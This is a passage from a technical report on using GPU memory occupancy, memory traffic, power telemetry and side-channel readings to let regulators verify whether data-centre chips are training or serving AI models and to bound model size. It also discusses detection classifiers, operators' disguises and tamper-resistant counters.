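*Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on Apple computers, reports that training all of a model's parameters often takes six to eight times as much memory as inference. That is close to the eightfold ratio between 16 bytes per parameter for training and 2 for inference. But the verifier can use this difference only if it knows the model's size, and the key-value cache can take up enough memory during inference to erase it.

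In the earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter model serving many users held 1,120 GB of data, as much as the same model in standard training. If each user's text is 128K (131,072) tokens long, it takes only 23 users to reach that amount.

LoRA fine-tuning causes the opposite problem. In the earlier example, training the parameters added to a frozen 70-billion-parameter model took only 11 GB, about as much as the caches for four users with 8,192 tokens each.

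Operators also tend to fill their chips' memory during both training and inference, so a nearly full chip is normal for either. A low reading is more useful to the verifier. For example, if the operator has declared a model with 70 billion parameters, a reading of 140 GB is too low for standard training. The operator could still be training, however, with the optimizer state moved to host memory.

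### More writing for each byte read

In each decode step, a chip reads all the parameters and every user's cache, then adds one token's keys and values to each cache. *Managed-Retention Memory* (Legtchenko, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft proposal for a new type of memory, estimates that decode reads over 1,000 bytes for each byte it writes. The estimate compares reading tens of gigabytes of parameters and cache with writing at most a few megabytes of new cache data.

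The ratio also follows from the earlier formula for decode traffic. If W is the size of the parameters in bytes, n the number of users, k the cache size per token and t the average length of the users' texts, then

bytes read / bytes written = (W + nkt) / nk = W / nk + t

Adding users shrinks the first term but not the second, so the ratio can't fall below the average number of tokens in a text, as long as the model reads its whole cache at every step. For the 70-billion-parameter model with 52 users and 8,192 tokens each, the ratio is about 16,400.

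This calculation leaves out the intermediate results that a chip writes to HBM between operations. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) reports that these can raise the write traffic of a decode step by up to 100 times. With the full increase, the ratio of reads to writes in the example would fall to 164, which is still a large imbalance. *HBFSim* (2026), a simulator for another kind of memory, is based on the same observation that almost every byte an inference server moves is a read.

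Memory reads during decode are easier to predict than writes. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) reports measurements of HBM traffic on a GH200 running a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across 60 test conditions, a formula based on the sizes of the parameters and the cache matched the measured reads to within 0.05% on average. The formula did not cover writes, which included traffic beyond the new cache data.

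Training also writes activations, gradients and optimizer state. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) describes training's use of gradients and optimizer state as write-heavy. Legtchenko and colleagues consider the access patterns of training distinct from those of inference but did not measure them. In the earlier example of 64 H100s, the minimum traffic of 455 TB per step is roughly 296 TB of reads and 159 TB of writes, or about 1.9 bytes read for each byte written.

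| Workload | Bytes read per byte written | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decode, counting only new cache data | 16,400 | Calculated for 70 billion parameters and 52 users |
| Decode, with 100 times as many writes | 164 | The same calculation |
| Prefill | 4.8 | Measured with Mistral 7B on a GB10 |
| Training with LoRA | 2.5 | Calculated for 70 billion frozen parameters |
| Training all parameters | 1.9 | Calculated for 70 billion parameters |
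| Adam update alone | 1 | Calculated |

The ratio clearly separates decode from training, and it could detect LoRA fine-tuning when occupancy does not. A LoRA job computes no gradients for the frozen parameters, but it still reads the whole model in both passes and stores activations for the backward pass.

Prefill is much harder to separate from training. In the test by Panigrahy and colleagues, Mistral 7B wrote about 5.2 MiB of activations for each prompt token. Training a model with the same 32 layers and hidden dimension of 4,096 would store about 4.3 MiB per token, according to the formula by Korthikanti and colleagues. Prefill therefore writes roughly as much activation data as the forward pass in training. The main difference is that inference soon discards the data, but a traffic counter doesn't record when data is discarded. The ratios for training are also based on minimum traffic.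 Large matrix multiplications often read the same data several times, so real training could easily reach the ratio of 4.8 measured for prefill.

A server that also generates answers would be easier to recognize as running inference. If Mistral 7B had followed its 1,510-token prompt with a 200-token answer, the ratio for the whole exchange would have been up to about 345. But operators can run prefill and decode on separate chips, and a chip that only processes prompts would have no decode traffic to identify it.

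The verifier would also need counters that separate reads from writes. NVML and DCGM combine them, so on Nvidia chips the verifier would have to use a profiler. AMD's FetchSize and WriteSize give separate totals, which makes this method more practical to try on AMD chips. None of the classification experiments described below used the ratio of reads to writes.

### A regular cycle

The amount of live data in memory rises and falls with each forward and backward pass. According to *ROAM* (2023), it usually peaks around the point where the chip calculates the model's error, although large temporary buffers can change this.

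In the 64-chip example, each group of eight chips processes 61 sequences in a 66-second step, or about one every 1.1 seconds. Each sequence adds 183 GB of activations to the group, so the live data on each chip rises and falls by about 23 GB, more than a quarter of an H100's memory. Such a large, regular swing would be strong evidence of training, but PyTorch's memory pool would hide most of it from NVML. Sampling once a second is also too slow, because it can only track cycles that last at least two seconds.

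The optimizer update, another part of the cycle, reads and writes equal amounts of data. How much it stands out depends on the job. According to *GradPIM* (2021), updates accounted for 22.4% of memory accesses when training ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, at full precision, and 45.9% in mixed precision. In the 64-chip example, where each group processes 61 sequences between updates, they account for less than half a percent.

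Power readings can show the cycle too. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. In their model of training, chips alternate between heavy computation and quieter communication about once a second. Their detector follows this rhythm even when the rhythm drifts. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the meter sampled at least twice a second.

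Inference has no such rhythm in the simulation, because servers add and remove requests at every decode step. Kimpson and colleagues assumed this behavior in their model, so the result can't show that real services lack a rhythm. A batch job that processes thousands of documents of equal length might well have one. Kimpson and colleagues also note that their meter detects a periodic schedule, not training itself, and that other periodic work can trigger it.

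The cycle's length also varies with the size of the cluster. The 66-second step in the 64-chip example would take about one second on 4,096 chips if the work divided perfectly. A verifier would therefore have to search a wide range of periods, which increases the risk of finding a match by chance.

An operator can disturb the rhythm to disguise training. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues simulated hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a whole day. In small-scale training experiments, this disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same quality.

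### Reinforcement learning

All three premises treat training and inference as separate activities, but reinforcement learning combines them. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, a grader scores them, and a training step makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Developers use this method extensively to teach models to reason.

Generation usually takes up most of each reinforcement learning cycle. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the cycle. In the survey's own smaller tests, it took 49% and 58%. If generation takes 90%, a verifier who checks a chip at one random moment has a 10% chance of finding it in the training phase. Finding it there at least once with 90% probability would require 22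 independent checks. Continuous monitoring would be much more effective than such spot checks.

The monitor's readings depend on how the operator arranges the work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes running generation and training on the same GPUs as the default for a single eight-GPU server. The generation software can move its parameters to host memory during training and bring them back afterwards. Occupancy then depends on the phase, but memory may stay mostly full in both. *NgramRL* (2026) describes GPU memory as already saturated in this kind of training, with parameters, gradients, optimizer state and the key-value cache competing for space.

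*CTRL* (2026) describes a system that runs generation and training on each GPU at the same time. Decoding leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, and training can use it. Because the two run together, a verifier has no switch between phases to look for, and the chip's memory traffic mixes both patterns.

Operators can also put generation and training on separate GPUs, as in the asynchronous systems that *ReFlow* (2026) discusses. A classifier that labelled the generation chips as inference would be correct, but the verifier would miss that they were part of a training job. How often the parameters change may help reveal this. Legtchenko and colleagues note that ordinary services overwrite a model's parameters only when they replace the model, typically after hours or longer. In reinforcement learning, the generation chips need new parameters after every update or every few updates.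 For a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, that means writing 140 GB each time. A counter that separated reads from writes could record these bursts, but researchers have not yet tested whether the bursts stand out in practice.

### Testing classification on 1,404 runs

Identifying jobs from GPU readings began as a way to manage shared computing centres. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released labelled readings from 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. Seven sensors measured processor and memory activity, used and free memory, two temperatures and power. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It identified which of 26 neural-network designs a job used with 93% accuracy from a minute of readings taken in the middle of the job. The same method reached only 82% on the first minute,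 perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data in similar ways. All the labelled jobs were training, so the work did not test whether such readings can distinguish training from inference.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether such readings can separate training from inference. They recorded nine NVML readings once a second: processor utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, processor clock speed, memory clock speed, and traffic in each direction over the PCIe link to the host. Collecting these did not measurably slow the workload. They report that the profiler behind Wave adds 1,200–5,300% to a workload's running time.

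The 1,404 runs used nine Nvidia GPU models, six of them with HBM. Of these runs, 446 were ordinary training, 421 were training disguised as something else, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. The training runs included language models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the inference runs included DeepSeek-V3.

Rahman and Tajdari divided the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each window, and trained a 400-tree random forest on them. The forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly as training or not. It identified 98.9% of training windows and mislabelled 3.06% of the other windows as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

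The classifier had not seen the runs in each test, but it could have learned from other runs of the same workload. Rahman and Tajdari also held out one whole workload at a time from training and tested the classifier on it, using only undisguised work. Average accuracy was 97.6%. They also trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, holding out each model in turn. It was fully accurate for eight of the nine models and over 99% accurate for the B200. The main test probably produced more errors because it included disguised training, which is harder to separate from inference.

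### How much of the result comes from memory

The 98.2% accuracy is for all nine readings together. Rahman and Tajdari did not report accuracy for the memory readings alone, so their result does not show that those readings are enough to separate training from inference.

Rahman and Tajdari's final design has two stages. One random forest uses all the statistics, including how much memory is in use, to classify work as AI or not. A second classifies AI work as training or inference. It ignores the absolute levels of memory, power and clock speed and uses only patterns over time, such as how much a reading varies and whether it repeats. They dropped the levels so that the classifier would not simply memorize the models and GPUs in its examples, and so that an operator could not fool it by imitating a typical inference level. This design does not assume that training holds more data. It is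 unclear whether the 98.2% figure applies to it, because their comparison of classifiers refers to all 166 statistics.

A later version of the classifier also measures how much the memory reading changes in the first 30 seconds and how long it takes to level off. These measures were added after a disguise that hid the usual build-up of memory caused an earlier version to misclassify work. They may partly reflect how the software allocates memory. A PyTorch training job often allocates more memory during its first steps, while vLLM allocates most of what it needs at the start. An operator who changed these allocation settings for ordinary reasons could change the measures without changing the type of work.

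Rahman and Tajdari rely most on energy, because training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as running inference on them. They argue that an operator can't avoid using this extra energy. But the verifier usually doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed. A chip running prefill at full speed processes three times as many tokens in the same time as one that is training, so the two could draw similar power.

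### Arithmetic intensity overlaps

A simpler test would use arithmetic intensity, which is low for decode and high for training, but it can mistake other workloads for training. Rahman and Tajdari tried it on an H100 with 286 configurations that involved no training, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range for training.

| Type of work | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Prefill with GPT-2 models | 115 |
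| Inference with convolutional image networks | 95 |
| Decode with GPT-2 models | 30 |
| Inference with image transformers | 19 |
| Inference in various number formats | 18 |
| Forward passes without a backward pass | 9 |

Much of the overlap came from prefill and image recognition. Prefill in 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly, while decode stayed limited by memory bandwidth. Rahman and Tajdari chose the configurations to find difficult cases, so 35% is not an estimate of how often real inference would look like training.

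Training and prefill can produce similar memory readings because both reuse each parameter across many tokens. Suppose a chip processes m tokens in one pass at 16 bits. In prefill, it does 2m FLOP and reads 2 bytes per parameter, which gives m FLOP per byte. In training, it does 6m FLOP and moves at least 8 bytes per parameter, which gives at most 0.75m FLOP per byte. Activation traffic lowers both figures, but the number of tokens matters far more than whether the chip is training. A prefill job with 8,000 tokens per pass would do many more FLOP per byte than a training job with 1,000.

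### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari developed the classifier and a set of disguises over five rounds, adding each round's new disguises to the classifier's training examples. Once trained on a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. A verifier would be more concerned about disguises the classifier had not been trained on, so Rahman and Tajdari also trained it on 19 of 20 families of disguise and tested it on the remaining one.

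| Disguised training the classifier had not seen | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
| Four families using several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Fifteen families, including those four | Over 90% |
| Four of the weaker families | 59.1–87.4% |
| Weakest family, based on LoRA | 42.6% |

The weakest result came from a disguise whose designers had access to an earlier version of the classifier. LoRA was well suited to disguise because it changes few parameters and leaves only a faint pattern in the readings. The result matters for rules that cover fine-tuning, but less for thresholds based on the compute used to train a large model from scratch.

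The multi-GPU results are more encouraging for a regulator concerned with large runs. Chips that train together exchange data in ways that are hard to hide, and all the multi-GPU disguises left recognizable patterns. But Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, while large runs use thousands of GPUs across many servers. They expect the communication patterns to remain distinctive at that scale but have not tested this.

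They also list multi-user inference as a gap in their data. This omission is serious because a busy service with a large cache is one of the main workloads a verifier would need to distinguish from training. The tests covered only Nvidia chips and disguises written in PyTorch, and an operator that wrote its own low-level programs might find other disguises.

The results also assume that the operator can't alter the counters. Monfared and colleagues consider this assumption unsafe on current chips if the operator controls the host. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need a way to read the counters without interference from the operator, a signed connection to the verifier, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version.

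### What 3.06% means for 10,000 chips

If the classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of windows, a data centre with 10,000 chips doing only inference would have about 306 chips flagged at any moment. A new window every 15 seconds makes 5,760 windows per chip per day, so the site would generate nearly 1.8 million false flags a day.

The verifier would also have trouble interpreting a flag. If 100 of the 10,000 chips were training, the classifier would flag about 99 of them and 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training.

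If errors were independent across windows, the verifier could reduce the expected number of falsely flagged chips from 306 to about 3 by requiring a chip to be flagged in at least three of five separate windows. Longer observation would reduce the number further and help catch disguised training that the classifier misses half the time.

But the errors are probably not independent. Overlapping windows share half their readings, and even separate windows from one chip usually cover the same software running the same model. If the classifier misclassifies that workload as training once, it is likely to do so again. A large service also runs identical software on many chips, so the same error affects them all. In the extreme case, the classifier would flag all 10,000 chips at one site and none at 32 others. The average error rate would still be about 3%, but waiting would not help the verifier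 at the site where every chip was flagged.

Kimpson found an error of this kind when he tested a published classifier on a small language model doing declared prefill. The classifier, which had been trained on recordings of electric current from another set of workloads, labelled 100% of the windows as training. A second version, trained without examples of disguised training, wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prefill but missed all the training in a run where training and inference shared the chip equally. A verifier would therefore need to measure the error rate on the operator's own declared work before relying on a published average.

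### The optimizer update outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) published the classifier in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 and measured the current about 10 million times a second. The operator can't forge these readings through software, but the verifier needs physical access to the chip.

The dataset contains 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. All the inference runs resembled prefill and used the same batch sizes as training. The result is more impressive because prefill is hard to distinguish from training by read-write ratio or arithmetic intensity, but the classifier was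 not tested on decode.

The optimizer update was the most recognizable part of training. It does little arithmetic for the data it moves, so memory bandwidth limits its speed and the chip draws less current than during the passes before and after it. An external probe can detect this brief dip, which reflects a change in the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic, but NVML would average it away.

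The dip may be harder to find in large training runs. Most models in the test trained on 4,096 tokens per batch. With one batch per step, the earlier formula implies that a standard Adam update takes about 10% as long as the arithmetic on an H200, compared with 0.014% in the 64-chip example. Sharing the update among thousands of chips shortens it further. Chips also wait for one another around the update, which could lengthen the dip, but the size of this effect can't be measured from the single-GPU recordings.

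Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises that were absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier detected at least 99% of training with three of them. LoRA was the hardest to detect, as in the NVML study, with a detection rate between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule that checked for the update's dip raised LoRA detection to at least 98%.

Kimpson used the same type of chip and probe, but his detector learned the current drawn during declared work, rather than during training, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including disguised ones, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The tests used a single model with only 168 million parameters and did not include the LoRA disguise.

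The detector also raised alarms for harmless undeclared work, so an alarm showed only that the chip was doing something undeclared. It also needed clean recordings of the declared work. If those recordings contained even a small amount of training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any extra alarms.

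## What a verifier can conclude from memory readings

A verifier could use memory readings to support three claims. The weakest is that no model on the chips exceeds a certain size. A stronger one is that the readings fit the work the operator has declared. The strongest is an estimate of N that doesn't rely on any declaration.

### An upper limit on model size

A set of chips can't hold more parameters than its total memory allows:

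N ≤ total HBM / fewest bytes per parameter

For 1,000 chips with 80 GB each, the total is 80 TB.

| Use of the chips | Bytes per parameter | Upper limit on N |
|---|---|---|
| Training with standard Adam | 16 | 5 trillion |
| Training with the most compact published version of Adam | 5 | 16 trillion |
| Inference at 16 bits | 2 | 40 trillion |
| Inference at 4 bits | 0.5 | 160 trillion |

A verifier can set an upper limit on model size from a reliable count of the chips and the memory capacity of each, without a memory counter. An occupancy reading can lower that limit if the chips' memory is partly empty, but operators usually keep it full.

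The limit fails if the operator keeps part of the model or its training state outside HBM. *MegaTrain* lists 2 to 4 TB of host memory for an H200 server. If the 1,000 chips were in 125 servers with 4 TB each, the operator would have another 500 TB, and the limit at 5 bytes per parameter would rise from 16 trillion to 116 trillion parameters. Disks and any chips the verifier had not found would raise it further.

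A verifier can also mistakenly rule out a model size by assuming the wrong number format. A verifier who assumed standard Adam would rule out a 10-trillion-parameter model on these chips, but an operator using the most compact version could fit the model's training state in 50 TB.

At a large site, the limit is usually too high to be useful. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is well below every figure in the table. The limit is more useful at small sites. To rule out training a 100-billion-parameter model at 5 bytes per parameter, a verifier could allow a site at most 500 GB of HBM, or six H100s. The memory-filling test could lower the limit at larger sites, but it would have to leave almost no free space. If it left 1 GB on each of 1,000 chips, the operator would still have 1 TB, enough for the training state of a 200-billion-parameter model, before counting activations.

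### Why size does not settle a compute threshold

Even an exact value for N would not be enough for the verifier to determine whether a training run had crossed a legal threshold, because training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, D. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. For a given N, the formula C = 6ND gives the number of tokens at which a model would reach each threshold.

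| Parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP | Tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 238 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 17 trillion |

A 70-billion-parameter model could be above the 10^26 FLOP threshold and a trillion-parameter model below it, depending on how many tokens each was trained on. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count toward training compute, so one like DeepSeek-V3 would reach the threshold after about 450 trillion tokens.

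The number of chips and how long they run give a more direct limit on compute. At an H100's theoretical maximum of 990 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, 1,000 chips need at least 117 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 3.2 years to reach 10^26. This calculation doesn't involve N. Memory readings could help by showing how much of that time the chips spent on training.

### Predicting the readings from a declaration

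To check a declaration, the verifier needs to know the model's design, the optimizer and number formats, the layout across chips, the micro-batch size, and any use of recomputation or offloading. It can then predict how much memory each chip should use and compare the prediction with the reading. Engineers already make such predictions, because a job that needs more memory than its chips have will crash.

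Yanjie Gao and colleagues published an early tool, DNNMem, in 2020. It goes through a model's operations in order and adds up the data that must be in memory at each one. Its code isn't public, so later researchers rebuilt it from the published description. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMem*, found that their version had an average error of 42.6% when they fine-tuned language models on one GPU. DNNMem doesn't handle mixed precision, and it doesn't count the optimizer state that training adds in the first step.

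Kim and colleagues' own tool accounts for both. Its error was at most 1.6% for four models on one GPU and averaged 3.0% for models with over a billion parameters on several GPUs. But the single-GPU test was easier than it sounds, because the researchers trained each model with the largest batch that fit, so all four nearly filled the GPU's 16,384 MB. Always guessing 16,384 MB would have given an error of at most 1.8%, and a lower average error than the tool's.

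*xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025) later compared four tools on other language models. LLMem had the largest errors, including one above 150%. The paper's own tool runs the first three training steps on a CPU, records when the program requests and frees memory, and simulates how PyTorch would reserve memory on a GPU. Its median error was about 4% for language models. In tests of three larger models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on an A100, its errors were 1.0%, 4.3% and 9.0%, compared with 37% to 52% for DNNMem.

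So far, *xMem* covers only training on a single GPU. It also needs the operator's training code, which many companies would refuse to hand over. Small details of the code affect how PyTorch reserves memory. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a program reserved either 196 MB or 118 MB for the same data, depending on when it freed one block.

The best results for training on several chips are very accurate but cover few set-ups. *Charon* (2026), which describes a simulator from ByteDance, reports errors below 0.4% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs. The developers had calibrated the simulator for communication buffers and fragmented memory. *SlimPack* (2025) reports an average error of 1.6% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 16 GPUs. Every prediction was too low, probably because the calculation left out communication buffers. A verifier could correct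 for a consistent error like this.

Other results are much worse. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Calculon, a 2023 simulator, on small Qwen3 models across eight chips. Its average error was 12.6% to 16.0% even on the runs used to calibrate it, although it ranked those runs by memory use almost perfectly. In a separate test on chips with 64 GiB of memory, it overestimated the memory use of several runs without recomputation by 13 to 29 GiB. It also predicted that 7 of 20 configurations would not fit, although all 20 had run, so a verifier who relied on it would have wrongly judged honest declarations of those 7 to be impossible.

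Memory use is especially hard to predict for unusual jobs. *DisaggKD* (2026), on training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", describes a job with both models on the same chips. The prediction was 59.9 GiB per chip, but the job needed 75.7 GiB at the point where it failed. The developers had no second run with the same teacher layout to calibrate against.

Reinforcement learning can also place several models on one chip. *RPEG* (2026) estimates the chip's peak memory use as

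peak = everything the models keep permanently + the largest temporary need of any one task

The tasks run one at a time, so only the largest temporary memory need affects peak use. If generating answers temporarily takes 40 GB and the training step takes 30 GB, the training step could need a third more memory without changing the peak. A verifier would therefore have to compare readings throughout the cycle to detect such an increase.

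Traffic seems harder to predict than occupancy when the verifier has only a general description of the job. In *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management*, Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on features such as the number of parameters and the batch size. For transformers, the best classifier chose the right 8 GB range of memory use 88% of the time, but the right level of memory activity (low, medium or high) only 62% of the time. The decode experiments on earlier chips show that traffic predictions can be far more accurate when the verifier knows the software in detail.

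The same researchers warn that a job can use different amounts of memory on different GPU models. A verifier would have to calibrate its predictions for each GPU model and probably recalibrate them after major software updates.

### What a match shows

If the verifier's predictions are accurate to within 3%, the verifier can't account for 2.4 GB of memory on one 80 GB chip, or 2.4 TB across 1,000 chips. The last two columns show the largest model whose training state could fit in this unexplained memory.

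| Prediction error | Unexplained memory per chip | Total on 1,000 chips | Parameters at 16 bytes each | Parameters at 5 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.32 GB | 0.32 TB | 20 billion | 64 billion |
| 3% | 2.4 GB | 2.4 TB | 150 billion | 480 billion |
| 16% | 12.8 GB | 12.8 TB | 800 billion | 2.6 trillion |

A second training job would also need room for activations and would slow down the declared work, which the verifier might notice. Chips running the same software are likely to have errors in the same direction, so their errors would not cancel out in the total as independent errors mostly would.

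A match is also weak evidence if many other workloads would give the same reading. The four models in Kim and colleagues' single-GPU test ranged from 125 million to 560 million parameters, but their readings were all between 16,100 and 16,378 MB, and the smallest model had the highest reading. An operator could have declared any of these models while training another, and the occupancy would have matched to within 2%.

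How strongly a match between memory readings and a declaration supports the declaration depends on how much more likely a match is when the declaration is true than when it is false. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a declaration is false, and that 95% of true declarations would match. If 80% of false ones would also match, because operators fill their memory anyway, a match lowers the chance of a false declaration only to about 9%. If only 5% of false ones would match, the chance falls to 0.6%.

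The verifier can estimate how distinctive a match is by predicting the readings for other workloads. Calculon takes less than 2 milliseconds per configuration, so it could evaluate half a million alternatives in about 15 minutes. If a prohibited workload would produce the same readings, the verifier needs more evidence. Wave applies the same principle when it searches for a model that contradicts the operator's claim.

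A verifier can also ask the operator to change the batch size during an inspection. In the earlier 80-layer example, live data totals about 1,213 GB with one sequence per micro-batch and 1,396 GB with two. The 183 GB difference is the activation memory for one sequence. Subtracting it from the first reading leaves 1,030 GB for the parameters, gradients and optimizer state, which corresponds to 64 billion parameters at 16 bytes each.

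This test removes most of the uncertainty about activations but not about the optimizer. At 5 bytes per parameter, the same 1,030 GB would correspond to 206 billion parameters. The test also requires a trustworthy count of live data. The operator could return to different work after the inspection.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the operator is cheating. The prediction may be wrong, as in *DisaggKD*, or an engineer may have changed a setting without updating the declaration. A verifier could reasonably treat a mismatch as grounds for asking questions or inspecting the site, but not for imposing a penalty.

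### Estimating size without a declaration

If the operator declares nothing, memory occupancy is consistent with a very wide range of model sizes. Suppose 1,000 full chips hold 80 TB of live data in total. Each chip could be training its own copy of the same 5-billion-parameter model under ordinary data parallelism, or all the chips together could hold one model 32,000 times larger, with 160 trillion parameters in 4 bits. If the verifier knows that the chips are training, the upper figure falls to 16 trillion, still 3,200 times the lower one. Activations also take up memory, so the model could have fewer than 5 billion parameters.

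The prediction tools start from a known model and calculate its memory use. A verifier can't simply run that calculation backwards, because many different models can use the same amount of memory.

With ordinary counters and no outside information about the job, a verifier could justify only a very wide range for the size of a model in training. Detailed traffic readings can give a much better estimate, as the Mistral 7B measurements showed, but so far only for inference and with some outside information.

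### Objections and replies

Supporters of memory readings consider them a cheap and fairly private way to check operators' reports. According to Ansari, an H100 already has counters for arithmetic, memory accesses, power, and traffic to the host and other chips. Adapting these counters would cost less than designing new hardware. Some readings, such as NVML's, hardly slow the chip. A byte count also contains no model weights, training data or user messages.

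Memory readings can be hard to interpret because the operator chooses the layout and can change it at any time. Requiring the operator to declare the layout in advance would help, since the verifier could then correct for duplicate copies and compare the declared groups with network traffic. But normal changes would generate a lot of paperwork. An operator that added chips during a run, as SK Telecom did, would have to update its declaration each time.

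Reinforcement learning weakens any rule that depends on a clear line between training and inference. A regulator could require operators to declare a whole reinforcement learning job as training, but the rule would also have to specify whether the compute used for generation counts toward the threshold.

Memory readings also raise a privacy concern. Banerjee and colleagues showed that byte counts can reveal a model's design, and a company that keeps its parameter count secret might not want anyone to estimate it to within 2%. Less frequent readings reveal less, but they also make a match less distinctive.

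A trusted device on the operator's premises could reduce this conflict by examining detailed readings and releasing only a conclusion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that could combine evidence from many chips and confirm that a model's training used less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. A similar device could report only whether memory use had stayed within the declared range. The device would still need the details of the declaration to calculate that range, so the operator would have to trust it with them. Heim and colleagues list privacy-preserving verification among the unsolved research problems.

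### Which uses need a tamper-resistant counter

Operators can access today's counters through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest way to meter compute against an operator determined to cheat. Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate, and specially protected hardware where the verifier needs stronger assurance.

Cloud providers can't always serve as independent sources. Heim and colleagues point out that some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with data centre operators. A company that runs its own data centres would be taking the readings used to investigate it.

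| Use | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|
| Setting an upper limit on model size | A verified count of chips, and checks on host memory and disks |
| Helping an independent cloud provider choose customers' jobs for closer review | Existing counters |
| Finding mistakes in a cooperative company's reports | Existing counters, together with the company's records |
| Confirming that chips are idle during a pause | A memory-filling test, which doesn't rely on the chip's counters |
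| Proving a violation against an operator that controls the machines | A tamper-resistant counter and other evidence |
| Checking a rival state's compliance with a treaty | Tamper-resistant counters that both sides trust, with physical inspections |

In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a tamper-proof enclosure would surround the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its reports, and it could also permanently disable the chip.

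The guarantee processor would sit between the chip and everything outside the enclosure, so it could observe transfers to host memory and other chips. This would help the verifier check for offloading and work out the layout. Traffic between the chip and its own HBM would stay inside the enclosure, so to measure it the guarantee processor would need access to the chip's internal counters or to a monitor under the memory, like the one in *Guaranteeable Memory*.

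Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips.

Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection of nuclear sites. Memory counters would meet this standard if an operator could not alter or interrupt their readings without leaving a trace. Current software falls short, because a gap in DCGM's readings can have an innocent cause.
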